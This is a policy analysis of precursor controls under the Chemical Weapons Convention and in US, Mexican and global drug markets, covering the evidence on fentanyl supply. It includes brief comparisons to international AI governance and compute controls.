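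The international lists were too narrow to cover the solvent, and the exporters breached the one rule that did apply, a licence requirement. Nobody showed that the solvent went into weapons, and the companies said that it was for ordinary industrial customers. Still, a licence requirement that exporters can overlook for more than two years is a weak barrier, even if customs investigators eventually find the shipments.

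Syria also had a simpler option in chlorine, which is not on any schedule because water treatment and much of the chemical industry depend on it. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The attacks violated the convention's ban on using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its schedules did not restrict access to chlorine.

### The first additions to Schedule 1

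The schedules stayed the same for more than twenty years. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent. Neither the agent nor its direct precursors were on the treaty's lists. The ban's broad definition of chemical weapons still made using the agent illegal, but no government had a duty to declare a laboratory that made it.

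Two sets of proposals followed, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia. On 27 November 2019, members approved changes based on both sets. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) records that the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the attack. From that day, governments had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of the newly listed chemicals. They had until 2 October to declare existing facilities that would continue to work with these chemicals in 2021.

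The treaty's members added four entries, two of them covering large families of agents, but did not add the precursors. The Australia Group could act faster than the treaty's slow procedure allowed, partly because it has fewer members, and it soon added 24 precursors. But it listed them individually, without the broad descriptions the treaty had used for the agents, and Costanzi and colleagues found that the 24 did not cover all the precursors of the agents in the new families.

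### How much the precursor controls achieved

The treaty has a very good record on its central measure, the destruction of declared stockpiles. Members declared roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these, from its own stockpile, in July 2023. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction.

Precursor controls contributed little to the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles. Most of the tonnage belonged to Russia and the United States, which had large chemical industries and did not need to buy precursors from abroad. They gave up their weapons because they had agreed to, after the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for keeping them. Inspections made it safer for each country to believe that the other was destroying its weapons too.

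The lists' effect on those who might seek chemical weapons is harder to judge. Few governments have tried to build a chemical arsenal since 1997. The supply controls may have deterred them, or the ban and the risk of exposure may have, or most may have had no use for such weapons anyway. These factors all changed over the same few years, and no comparable group of countries had the ban without the lists.

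Purchasing histories are better evidence because they show what buyers did when a supplier refused. Iraq invested in its own precursor plants, and Syria appears to have switched to a different precursor. The controls probably delayed both programs and made them more expensive, but both governments went on to use chemical weapons. A small group with less money and expertise would presumably find the same obstacles harder to overcome, but Aum Shinrikyo never faced them.

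Syria's declared stockpile was incomplete. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 more aerial bombs. The government of Bashar al-Assad had never declared them, and they came to light after it fell, although inspectors had been working in Syria since 2013. This work also depends on continued funding, and Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) warned that the United States had stopped paying for efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

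### What AI researchers have taken from the treaty

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the OPCW and four other security arrangements to draw lessons for agreements between states on developing advanced AI. Because of this focus, it takes more from the treaty's institutions than from its lists of precursors.

The main lesson Wasil and colleagues draw is that an agreement needs verification. They contrast the OPCW with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to that treaty but ran a secret bioweapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, which was discovered only when scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues add that the OPCW reserves some seats on its 41-member Executive Council for countries with advanced chemical industries and offers members help with peaceful chemistry. An AI body might similarly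 give leading AI countries more influence and share useful applications with the others.

To enforce the convention, the OPCW can suspend a member's rights, as it did with Syria in April 2021, and can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council. Russia used its veto there to protect Syria. An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would face the same obstacle, and several of the countries most able to build dangerous AI systems hold vetoes.

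*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its power to order a challenge inspection, though some writers count that power among the features crucial to the OPCW's effectiveness. The power is strong on paper because the target may not refuse and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop a visit. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no record of it exposing one, even in Syria. An AI treaty with the same clause could not count on governments to invoke it against each other.

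Later proposals borrow more of the supply controls and apply them mainly to the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the treaty as a model that works even where harmful uses resemble legitimate ones and producers can easily hide. The Syrian bombs cast doubt on whether it works when producers can easily hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, draws on the declaration and inspection of weapons plants. Chemical Weapons Convention members declared 97 such plants, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The draft would similarly gather AI chips in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schedules that sort chemicals by risk as a useful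 precedent, but cautions that every such analogy has significant limits.

Chips suit this approach because they are physical, few companies make them, and an inspector can count them. The treaty's thresholds in tonnes roughly correspond to the thresholds in computing power that some AI laws already use. Models are a worse fit. An inspector who compares a warehouse's stock with its records might notice that someone has diverted a tonne of a precursor, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was.

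## Methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine: what precursor controls did to drug markets

Drug markets are the best-measured case of upstream control. US drug agents buy methamphetamine undercover and record its price and purity, while hospitals and police forces count admissions and arrests each month. Governments have introduced dozens of precursor controls since 1989, at known dates, so researchers can check whether these figures changed when a chemical became harder to get.

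Precursor controls, if they work, reduce drug use by raising the price of drugs. A producer who loses access to a chemical can give up, switch to a different chemical, or smuggle or steal the old one. Because switching and smuggling take time and money, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) predicts at least a temporary shortage, a higher price and, since drug users respond to price, less use. Some of the chemicals, such as solvents, never become part of the drug and are known to specialists as essential chemicals, but the laws control them in much the same way.

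Most of the studies use interrupted time-series analysis. This method fits a model to monthly figures from before and after a rule, allowing for trends and seasons, and tests whether the level of the figures shifted when the rule took effect. Many studies also test a series that the rule should not have affected, such as marijuana arrests, to see whether something else changed the whole drug market.

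### The 1995 supply cut

In mid-1995 US authorities shut down a company that was diverting precursors to methamphetamine producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests also halved, but the paper found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

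The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. If admissions halve at once and then recover in a straight line over eighteen months, the total avoided equals four and a half months of normal admissions. That is a large but one-time benefit from closing one company.

The market reacted so quickly because a drug laboratory uses up its precursor with every batch and has to keep buying more. A control can therefore have an effect even after years of unrestricted supply. The same is not true of open-weight AI models, because someone who has downloaded a model's weights never needs to obtain them again.

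The cause of the 1995 shortage is less clear. James Cunningham, who led twelve of the main studies in this field, credited a federal rule on ephedrine tablets that took effect that August. He and Lon-Mu Liu found that hospital admissions in California fell by 48% and arrests by 51%. Dobkin and Nicosia linked almost exactly the same falls to the closure, so the two teams were almost certainly measuring the same shortage.

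Cunningham and Liu's 2003 paper also found sharp falls in hospital admissions after federal rules in 1989 and 1997. In an editorial on that paper, Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, checked the three dates against other national figures:

| Year of rule | Emergency department mentions of methamphetamine | Mentions of other drugs | Other indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
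| 1989 | −40% | −25% | Price rose for nine months, from $219 to $250 per pure gram |
| 1995 | −31% | +6% | Positive tests among arrestees and treatment admissions fell; price did not rise |
| 1997 | −33% | +4% | Positive tests fell in only one of five cities; treatment admissions did not fall; price rose about 10% for one quarter |

The evidence for 1995 is the strongest, because several indicators are consistent and other drugs did not decline along with methamphetamine. It is odd that the national price stayed flat when Dobkin and Nicosia found a tripling, but their figures come from California, and a spike of less than four months in one state could easily be lost in a noisy national series.

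The 1989 result is less certain. In August of that year, the Medellín trafficking syndicate assassinated the leading candidate for Colombia's presidency, and the Colombian and US governments responded by attacking cocaine production and shipping. Emergency department mentions of cocaine, heroin and marijuana each fell by about a third. Reuter and Caulkins suggest that whatever caused those falls may also explain some or even most of the 35% fall in California's methamphetamine admissions.

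A later Cunningham study partly answers this question. In California, arrests for methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine fell after the 1989 law, which covered chemicals used for all three. Arrests for marijuana, which needs no precursor, did not fall, as one would expect if the law was responsible. But emergency department figures for marijuana did fall, so the answer depends on which data one trusts.

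### What 37 interventions add up to

The broadest survey of the evidence is *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray. They found 26 studies that met their standards, covering 37 interventions, of which they judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The effects they cite include a doubling in price, a 40% cut in purity and a 43% fall in past-month drug use, each from a different study. No study found that users had moved to other drugs.

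According to the review, some of the failed rules covered chemicals that producers were not using, others affected only small producers, and the rest failed because suppliers found new sources or routes.

A government could not expect its next rule to succeed at a rate of 14 in 37. The 14 successes include both the 1995 rule and the 1995 closure, which probably share one effect. Four more are US state laws that count as successes because police found fewer drug laboratories, whether or not the drug became scarcer. Another is dated January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten its controls. Giommoni had himself complained a year earlier that two of Cunningham's three studies of Mexico date the controls from November 2005, while the third uses January, which coincides with a sharp turn in its data.

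The 26 studies are also not fully independent, since Cunningham's team produced twelve of them. Twenty used data from the United States, and 23 were about methamphetamine. In seven studies, the reviewers saw a high risk that unrelated events had influenced the outcome.

Giommoni and colleagues reply that they included only studies whose designs met the minimum standards of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, and then rated each study for bias. They add that some of the newer studies use the fact that US states acted at different times, which makes a coincidence less likely. They therefore have "a reasonable degree of confidence" that the interventions caused most of the changes. They don't claim that the results apply everywhere, and they note that no study in the review measured how strictly anyone enforced the rules.

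Enforcement may matter a good deal. Both company closures in the review, the 1995 one and a 2007 case in Mexico, worked, compared with five of the ten rules on wholesale trade and seven of the 25 on retail sales. Two cases are few, and researchers probably chose to study them because something dramatic had happened. Still, removing a large source of diverted chemicals plausibly does more than adding paperwork for every honest seller.

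### From bulk powder to cold medicine

The wholesale rules began with the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which took effect in late 1989. It required importers, exporters, manufacturers and distributors to keep records, report suspicious transactions and give 15 days' notice of large imports or exports. Officials could inspect the records, stop shipments and disqualify customers.

The act covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the usual methamphetamine precursors, but only as bulk powder, so producers turned to tablets. The 1995 rule covered tablets in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient, but not those that combined it with another medicine. Rules in 1996 and 1997 closed that gap but exempted blister packs, and a 2001 rule that lowered the purchase limit from 24 grams to 9 kept that exemption. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg,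 2013) describes each federal rule as pushing producers towards whatever form remained unregulated. Producers could make these substitutions without new chemistry because only the form or packaging of the ingredient changed.

By 2004 the unregulated form was cold medicine on pharmacy shelves. Over the next two years 35 states restricted its sale, and a federal law followed in 2006. Shops had to keep the packets behind a counter or in a locked cabinet. Customers could buy only a few grams and typically had to show identification and sign a logbook.

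Dobkin and colleagues compared states before and after their laws took effect, using the different starting dates to separate the laws' effects from national trends. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%. The decline was greatest among small laboratories, so domestic production fell less, by about 25%. But the study found no rise in the purity-adjusted price and no change in drug arrests or in the share of workers or hospital patients who tested positive. People were apparently getting methamphetamine from outside their state.

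Fewer laboratories is a real gain, since they produce toxic waste in places where people live. It is just not the gain that precursor controls promise. Mississippi went further in 2010 and put the medicines on prescription. The economists Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, estimated a 77% fall in laboratory seizures, again with no effect on price. (Scott Cunningham is not the James Cunningham of the time-series studies.)

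D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, reported larger effects in an early draft, in which the same state laws briefly raised prices, cut arrests for drug sales by 23% and reduced property and violent crime by 8% to 16%. According to the 2025 review, however, the published version shows an increase in crime of about 3%. Unless the result reversed before publication, either the draft or the review has the direction wrong, so the review's entry on crime is weak evidence either way.

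Retail controls also affected far more people than wholesale controls did, and nearly all of them were buying medicine for a cold. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that precursor control was probably worthwhile at first. Producers then adapted, which weakened the controls, but people buying cold medicine could not adapt and continued to bear the burden. Reuter and Caulkins made the related argument in 2003 that a rule's benefit depends on its total effect over time rather than the size of the initial drop. By that standard, a permanent rule whose effect lasts two years is worthwhile only if that effect is very large.

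### How imports absorbed the price rise

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, studied the same 2004 to 2006 laws and estimated how much imports from Mexico offset their effect. They first compared changes in laboratory seizures across regions as the laws took effect, and found that seizures fell most in the middle of the country. This pattern fits a shift to imports, because regions differed in how easily they could replace local methamphetamine with Mexican supplies.

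They then fitted an economic model to data on seizures and prices. In the model, the laws raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imports made the effect on prices 62% to 83% smaller than it would have been if buyers could not have turned to Mexico.

Suppose a quantity of methamphetamine costs $100, and a precursor law would raise the price to $200 if there were no imports. If imports offset 62% of that $100 increase, the buyer pays $138. If they offset 83%, the buyer pays $117.

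Freylejer and Orr's own estimates are somewhat larger because they found that costs more than doubled. According to the review's summary of their results, prices rose by 30% to 35% near the Mexican border and by 40% to 55% in the areas farthest from it. The imported share of methamphetamine rose from about 60% to 75–85% near the border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the farthest areas.

A price increase of a third or more would be a respectable result for a drug policy, but Dobkin and colleagues looked for a price increase after the same laws and found none. The estimates of cost and lost effect come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions in a way that a count of laboratories does not. Both studies support the main conclusion that domestic production fell and foreign production filled most of the gap.

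This kind of displacement would matter just as much for a rule on AI developers in one country. If users could switch to a comparable foreign model, the rule's remaining effect would depend on that model's quality and price, and only a little on how strict the rule was.

Precursor controls had similar problems in Canada and the Czech Republic. Canada introduced three rules for precursor dealers in 2003 and 2004, covering licences, record-keeping and identity checks. Methamphetamine purity in the United States rose by 16 percentage points after the first rule and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. Acute hospital admissions in Canada rose by about 20% after each of the last two. The study's explanation was that large, sophisticated producers had replaced small ones. Giommoni doubts this because other research found growing numbers of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada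 at the time, and because he finds it hard to see why rules introduced so close together should have had opposite effects on purity.

The Czech Republic tightened its retail rules for precursors in 2009. The only European study in the review, Petruželka and Barták's *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (2020), found no fall in arrests or in hospital admissions for non-fatal intoxication. Better-organised groups took over the trade and bought their precursors in neighbouring countries that had not changed their rules.

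### Why heroin and cocaine recovered more slowly

The 1989 act also covered acetic anhydride, which heroin producers use, and potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use. In December 2006 the United States added sodium permanganate, a direct substitute for the potassium compound. Distributors had to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and record domestic sales of 55 kilograms or more and international sales of 500 kilograms or more. Cunningham's team reported these effects in the United States:

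| | Heroin after 1989 | Cocaine after 1989 | Cocaine after 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +93% | +36% | +100% |
| Purity | −40% | −4% | −35% |
| Seizures | −27% | −28% | −22% |
| Duration | 2 to 5 years | 1 to 2 years | Little or no recovery in at least 5 years of data |

By the review's estimate, methamphetamine controls typically lasted between four months and two years. Giommoni and colleagues think heroin and cocaine producers are less adaptable than methamphetamine producers because they cannot easily move their production sites and have fewer workable chemicals to switch to.

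The 2006 rule fits this explanation well. US production and exports of sodium permanganate had surged in the early 2000s, presumably because cocaine producers were using it to get around the control on potassium permanganate. The new rule removed a substitute they already depended on. By contrast, a 2005 rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride had no visible effect, because heroin producers were using the pure chemical. It may still have kept them from switching to mixtures. A rule that prevents substitution before anyone tries it will look like a failure in a time series, so some of the 23 rules the review rated ineffective may have done more than it found.

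The contrast between the drugs is less clear than the averages suggest. The 1989 effect on cocaine lasted no longer than many of the effects on methamphetamine, and one of Cunningham's own studies found that methamphetamine's purity did not begin to recover until three years after the 1989 act. The case for long-lasting effects depends mostly on heroin after 1989 and cocaine after 2006, and there are problems with both.

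The heroin study had no comparison series, so it cannot rule out the general fall in drug indicators at the end of 1989 as an explanation. For cocaine that year, the Colombian crackdown is an even more obvious rival explanation, because it sharply raised cocaine prices at almost the same time as the act took effect. Cunningham, Callaghan and Liu tried to address such coincidences in *US federal cocaine essential ('precursor') chemical regulation impacts on US cocaine availability* (2015) by testing four rules with different dates. But the two rules between 1989 and 2006, on acids and on a solvent, each affected only one of the three indicators.

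One of Giommoni's two objections to the 2006 result is that cocaine prices and purity in the United States appeared to respond at once, even though cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street. Cunningham's team replied that producers held no stockpiles of the chemicals. That explains why processing in Colombia would slow quickly, but not what happened to the cocaine already on its way north.

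The other objection is that Colombia changed its policy at the same time. Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006 and shifted anti-drug efforts from destroying coca crops to disrupting production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009 cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory shutdowns by 26%. A later evaluation found the new approach more effective than the old one, so the policy change could account for at least part of the shortage.

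The claimed effect is very large. In a later study, *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (2016), Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan linked the 2006 rule to a 32% fall in the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year, or about 1.9 million fewer people. Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the 2003 editorial, wrote that the 2015 paper was either the "most significant drug policy paper of this century" or wrong.

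Midgette and Reuter (2024) instead attribute the long decline in US cocaine use to lower demand, perhaps because methamphetamine became so cheap. They note that Andean cocaine production has grown substantially over the past decade. Their argument applies better to recent years than to 2007, but it is still a reason to doubt that one chemical rule caused the whole decline.

Every country's cocaine comes from South America, so if the permanganate rule disrupted production there, prices and purity should also have changed in other importing countries. Checking for those changes would be a good test of the claim, and Giommoni and colleagues recommend it. Until someone does it, the methamphetamine results from the 1990s, which an independent team has confirmed, deserve much more weight than the cocaine results.

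### Mexico's controls and the change of precursor

As production moved to Mexico, so did the effort to control it. In November 2005 the Mexican government began to limit pseudoephedrine imports to what lawful users needed. It restricted distribution in 2006, and in March 2007 it moved against Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company it accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, seizing more than $200 million in cash. A prescription requirement followed that September and an almost complete ban in July 2008. Cunningham's team measured admissions for methamphetamine treatment on both sides of the border:

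| Measure | Change in Mexico | Change in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Import limits, November 2005 | −12% | −11% |
| Company closure, March 2007 | −56% | −48% |
| Prescription requirement, September 2007 | None | None |
| Ban, July 2008 | −15% | None |

The strictest measure had one of the smallest effects, probably because it came last, and the import limits and the closure had already cut off much of the supply by July 2008. Past-year methamphetamine use in the United States fell 35% after the closure. Use had partly recovered by 2013 but was still below its level before the closure when the data ended in 2014. If that estimate is right, it is another exception to the rule that methamphetamine markets recover within two years.

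Producers responded by changing precursors. Methamphetamine made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine is the most potent type, while the main alternative, a chemical called P-2-P, produced weaker mixtures. Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues (2013), in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, found that one weaker type rose from about 4% of the methamphetamine samples in a US drug enforcement database before the controls to about 37% in 2010. The most potent type declined sharply, then recovered only partly in the western states and hardly at all in the centre and south. Samples of heroin, cocaine and marijuana generally showed no such change.

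They concluded that much of the US supply had become potentially less harmful, because weaker drugs usually cause less dependence. So a control that people evade can still do some good if the substitute harms users less.

The advantage did not last. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation among people injecting* describes how Mexican producers used the alternative precursor to make a purer drug on a larger scale, and outpaced US producers. US authorities seized 75% more methamphetamine samples in 2019 than in 2014. Midgette and Reuter report that the drug is now cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s, when federal precursor controls were new. The controls did not prevent this, though they did not necessarily cause it. They may have helped large producers by removing small competitors.

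Most of the rules that researchers have evaluated date from 2010 or earlier, before fentanyl reshaped the US market and before designer precursors, made to fall outside the legal lists, became a common way around controls. For the recent period there are seizure figures but no comparable evaluations. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives global totals for 2014 to 2024 in its World Drug Report 2026. According to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, methamphetamine seizures tripled over the decade, while the quantity of precursors that authorities intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94%.

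Together, the first two figures mean that, per tonne of methamphetamine seized, authorities intercepted about one-twentieth as much precursor in 2024 as in 2014. The comparison is rough, because the mix of chemicals changed and seizures depend on police effort as well as the amount traded. UNODC attributes the declines to larger-scale production, relocation to countries with weaker controls and changes in reporting, including a narrower definition of a laboratory. The narrower definition lowers the laboratory count, so the 94% figure overstates the decline.

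Producers have changed precursors again. Between 2014 and 2021 they relied increasingly on P-2-P and related chemicals, which still dominate precursor seizures in Mexico and Europe. Some of these then came under international control, and after 2022 producers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two-thirds of all methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024. The controls on the newer chemicals apparently made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine worth obtaining again, although the United States has regulated both since 1989.

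## Fentanyl precursors and chemicals designed to avoid the lists

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors have used as a painkiller and anaesthetic since 1959. Illicit producers make it from industrial chemicals rather than crops, and it is so potent that a few tons can supply a very large number of users. Its precursors are harder to control than those of methamphetamine were in the 1990s, because producers can now order chemicals designed to fall outside the law. Yet US deaths from fentanyl have fallen steeply since 2023, and some of the best-known drug-market researchers think a shortage of precursors may explain much of the decline.

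### How the UN lists a precursor

The international rules are in article 12 of the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking, which 191 states have joined. The convention has two lists. Table I mostly contains chemicals that become part of the drug, and Table II mostly contains solvents, acids and other processing chemicals. Governments must monitor trade in both and look out for suspicious orders. Adding a chemical takes four steps:

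1. A government or the INCB notifies the UN Secretary-General that a chemical may need control.
2. The INCB assesses it. To recommend control, it must find that traffickers frequently use the chemical and that the resulting drugs do enough harm to warrant international action. It also considers the chemical's lawful uses and how easily lawful users and traffickers could switch to something else.
3. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, votes on it. Listing needs a two-thirds majority.
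4. The decision takes effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it to governments.

INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025) gives the dates of the latest large round of additions. On 19 March 2024 the Commission voted to add two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, which brought the two tables to 51 chemicals. The controls began on 3 December, so anyone who followed the Commission's meetings knew more than eight months ahead which chemicals to replace.

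The second step probably causes a longer delay, because a chemical qualifies only once traffickers are already using it frequently. The INCB also relies on governments to tell it what traffickers are using, and many do not. Only 81 states submitted their 2023 annual form on time, and by November 2024 only 33 governments had supplied any information on methods of diversion and illicit manufacture.

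### How advance notice stops a shipment

For Table I chemicals, an importing government can ask to be notified of every shipment before it leaves. The exporting government must then send the names of the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected date and point of entry. Officials in the importing country can check whether the importer exists, whether it placed the order and whether the amount fits its business. If something is wrong, they object, and the exporting government can hold the goods. This is more useful for prevention than the annual trade declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are made long after the goods have arrived.

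The INCB runs an online system for these notices. Mishra reported that governments used it to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. The three tons of fentanyl precursor that they stopped in March of that year could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). The chemical had been in Table I only since December 2024, so if the same order had gone through four months earlier, the exporting government would have had no treaty duty to announce it.

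So a listing can start to work within months, at least against traders who declare their goods truthfully. But Article 12 doesn't require the importing government to answer a notice, and 13 countries have not told the INCB which authority is responsible for precursors, so notices sent to them may go unread.

### From finished fentanyl to precursors

China was at first the main source of fentanyl itself. In 2016 and 2017 it supplied 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from incoming shipments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Regulators could not keep up by listing fentanyl's chemical relatives one at a time, because the INCB knows of 183 with no legitimate use and laboratories could make thousands. In 2019 China therefore controlled fentanyl-type drugs as a class, so a new variant was illegal as soon as someone made it.

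The class control worked as intended. The US State Department reported in 2025 that almost no fentanyl had arrived directly from China since the control took effect. But Mexican trafficking groups took over production using Chinese precursors, and US deaths involving synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. The pandemic contributed to that rise, so the doubling does not measure the effect of the move to Mexico. Still, the case shows that a government can close one supply route almost completely without reducing the harm the drug causes.

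The UN had begun listing fentanyl precursors before this shift. It added two in 2017, three in 2022 and two in 2024, for a total of seven as of May 2026. China, the main supplier, was slow to follow. It began controlling the three precursors from the 2022 round in September 2024, nearly two years after the UN's listing took effect, and the last two in July 2025 (Liu, 2026, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives).

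Unlisted chemicals remained on sale throughout. The State Department complained in 2025 that China had often taken no action against companies that sold them for making fentanyl and other drugs.

### Designer precursors and the attempts to list them in advance

Designer precursors are usually close chemical relatives of controlled ones, with no recognised legitimate use. They help explain why so few of the chemicals in the INCB's 2024 report were under international control. According to that report, governments had seized almost 56 tons of one series of designer precursors for amphetamine and methamphetamine, compared with just over 15 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. None of that series was in the UN tables until December 2024. These chemicals yield different amounts of drug per ton, but the weights show that the trade in unlisted precursors was substantial.

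Governments can ban designer precursors broadly with almost no harm to legitimate users, because no lawful industry needs these chemicals. A broad ban on cold medicine would have affected many legitimate users, as would a broad ban on most of the changes that people make to AI models.

The UN has started to exploit this weakness. In 2024 it listed the 16 amphetamine-type precursors as two series, with most of them in footnotes to their parent chemicals. Both series still consist of named chemicals, so a chemist can look for a relative that the footnotes leave out. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists open-ended families of chemicals, which are harder to evade this way.

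Watch lists are faster because they need no vote. The INCB has kept one since the 1990s for unlisted chemicals that it has good reason to think traffickers use. The list covers groups of derivatives as well as individual chemicals, but it creates no legal duties. A parallel notice system for unlisted chemicals is also voluntary. In 2024, 42 governments used it and 66 importing governments regularly received notices through it.

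About 50 countries control at least one chemical that the UN tables omit. A UN resolution also encourages governments to control groups of related chemicals, as the INCB noted in its 2022 report. But a producer can respond by ordering from a country without these controls.

The European Commission proposed a broader approach in December 2025. According to a summary written for trading partners and reproduced by the Bangladesh Trade Portal, the proposal would create a legal category for designer precursors. It would cover close relatives of already controlled precursors if they have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. Anyone who wanted to trade in or use one would have to notify the authorities beforehand or obtain a licence, depending on the quantity and purpose.

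This would reverse the usual presumption that people may trade in a chemical until a government lists it. Research laboratories could still obtain what they need. But it would be difficult to decide what counts as a close relative. If the law relies on a definition, customs officers will find it hard to apply, as they do with families of weapons precursors. If officials have to name each relative first, some of the delay will return.

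### The case for a supply shock

US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell 34%, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to final figures in Liu's testimony. The provisional figure for 2025 is about 38,000. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) suggest that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade led to sharp reductions in deaths from the middle or end of 2023. Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins co-wrote the paper, though they had questioned large claims for precursor controls since 2003.

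Their evidence comes from several independent sources, which Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, describes in some detail:

- *Purity.* Drug dealers who run short often dilute the product instead of raising the price. The average purity of fentanyl powder that US authorities seized fell from about 25% at its peak in 2023 to about 11% by the end of 2024.
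- *Seizures.* The number of fentanyl seizures reported by forensic laboratories peaked in the first half of 2023 and was 37% lower by the second half of 2024. Police might have been making less effort, but fentanyl was a political priority throughout.
- *Users' reports.* The researchers counted mentions of "drought" and similar terms in drug forums on Reddit, a discussion site, and read the posts to check that they were about fentanyl. Complaints rose from July 2023 and became so common that moderators temporarily banned them. They surged again when the ban ended in mid-2024.
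- *Canada.* Opioid deaths there began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, as did ambulance calls and hospital admissions. Dealers also began to replace fentanyl with related drugs, as one would expect in a shortage.

Vangelov and colleagues connect the shortage to precursors by comparing the United States with Canada. Mexican groups supply the United States with finished fentanyl, while Canadian producers mostly import the chemicals and make the drug themselves. A crackdown at the US border or a war between Mexican cartels should therefore have left Canada largely unaffected, but Mexican and Canadian producers both depend on chemicals from China.

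There is also a precedent. When heroin became scarce in Australia in the early 2000s, opioid overdose deaths fell by 60%.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that dealers may have sold as many bags and pills as before with less fentanyl in each, so not all of this evidence shows that fewer were on sale. It also notes that Reddit users are not representative of people who take fentanyl, which Vangelov and colleagues acknowledge. The first objection matters little for deaths, because a weaker dose is less likely to kill however many bags are sold. It matters more for precursors, because dealers might dilute fentanyl for reasons other than a shortage.

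### Whether the dates fit

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed rebuttal. It compares the same national purity figures with deaths in each of the four US census regions, first while purity was rising and then while it was falling.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 | Change in monthly death rate, October 2023 to September 2024 |
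|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |
| *Purity of powder* | *From 12.8% to 25.8%* | *From 24.7% to 11.2%* |

Deaths fell everywhere except the West in the first period, when purity doubled, though they should have risen if purity drives deaths. Purity was still close to its peak in September 2023, two months after Reddit users began to complain of a drought. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that the death rate had already peaked in 45 states before mid-2023, when those complaints began, and in 25 of those by the end of 2021.

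Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether the match in the second period might be a coincidence. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. Inflation and consumer confidence had stronger correlations with deaths, at 0.63 and −0.73, though neither directly causes overdoses. Many things rose during the pandemic and fell afterwards, and any two that did will correlate whether or not they are connected.

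These are good reasons not to rely on the national purity series, but they don't rule out a shortage. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which produces the series, told its staff in 2023 to concentrate on seizures of more than 800 grams. Wholesale drugs are purer than street drugs, so some of the apparent rise in purity may have come from the change in sampling. If so, the fact that deaths didn't rise along with measured purity is also only weak evidence against the supply shock.

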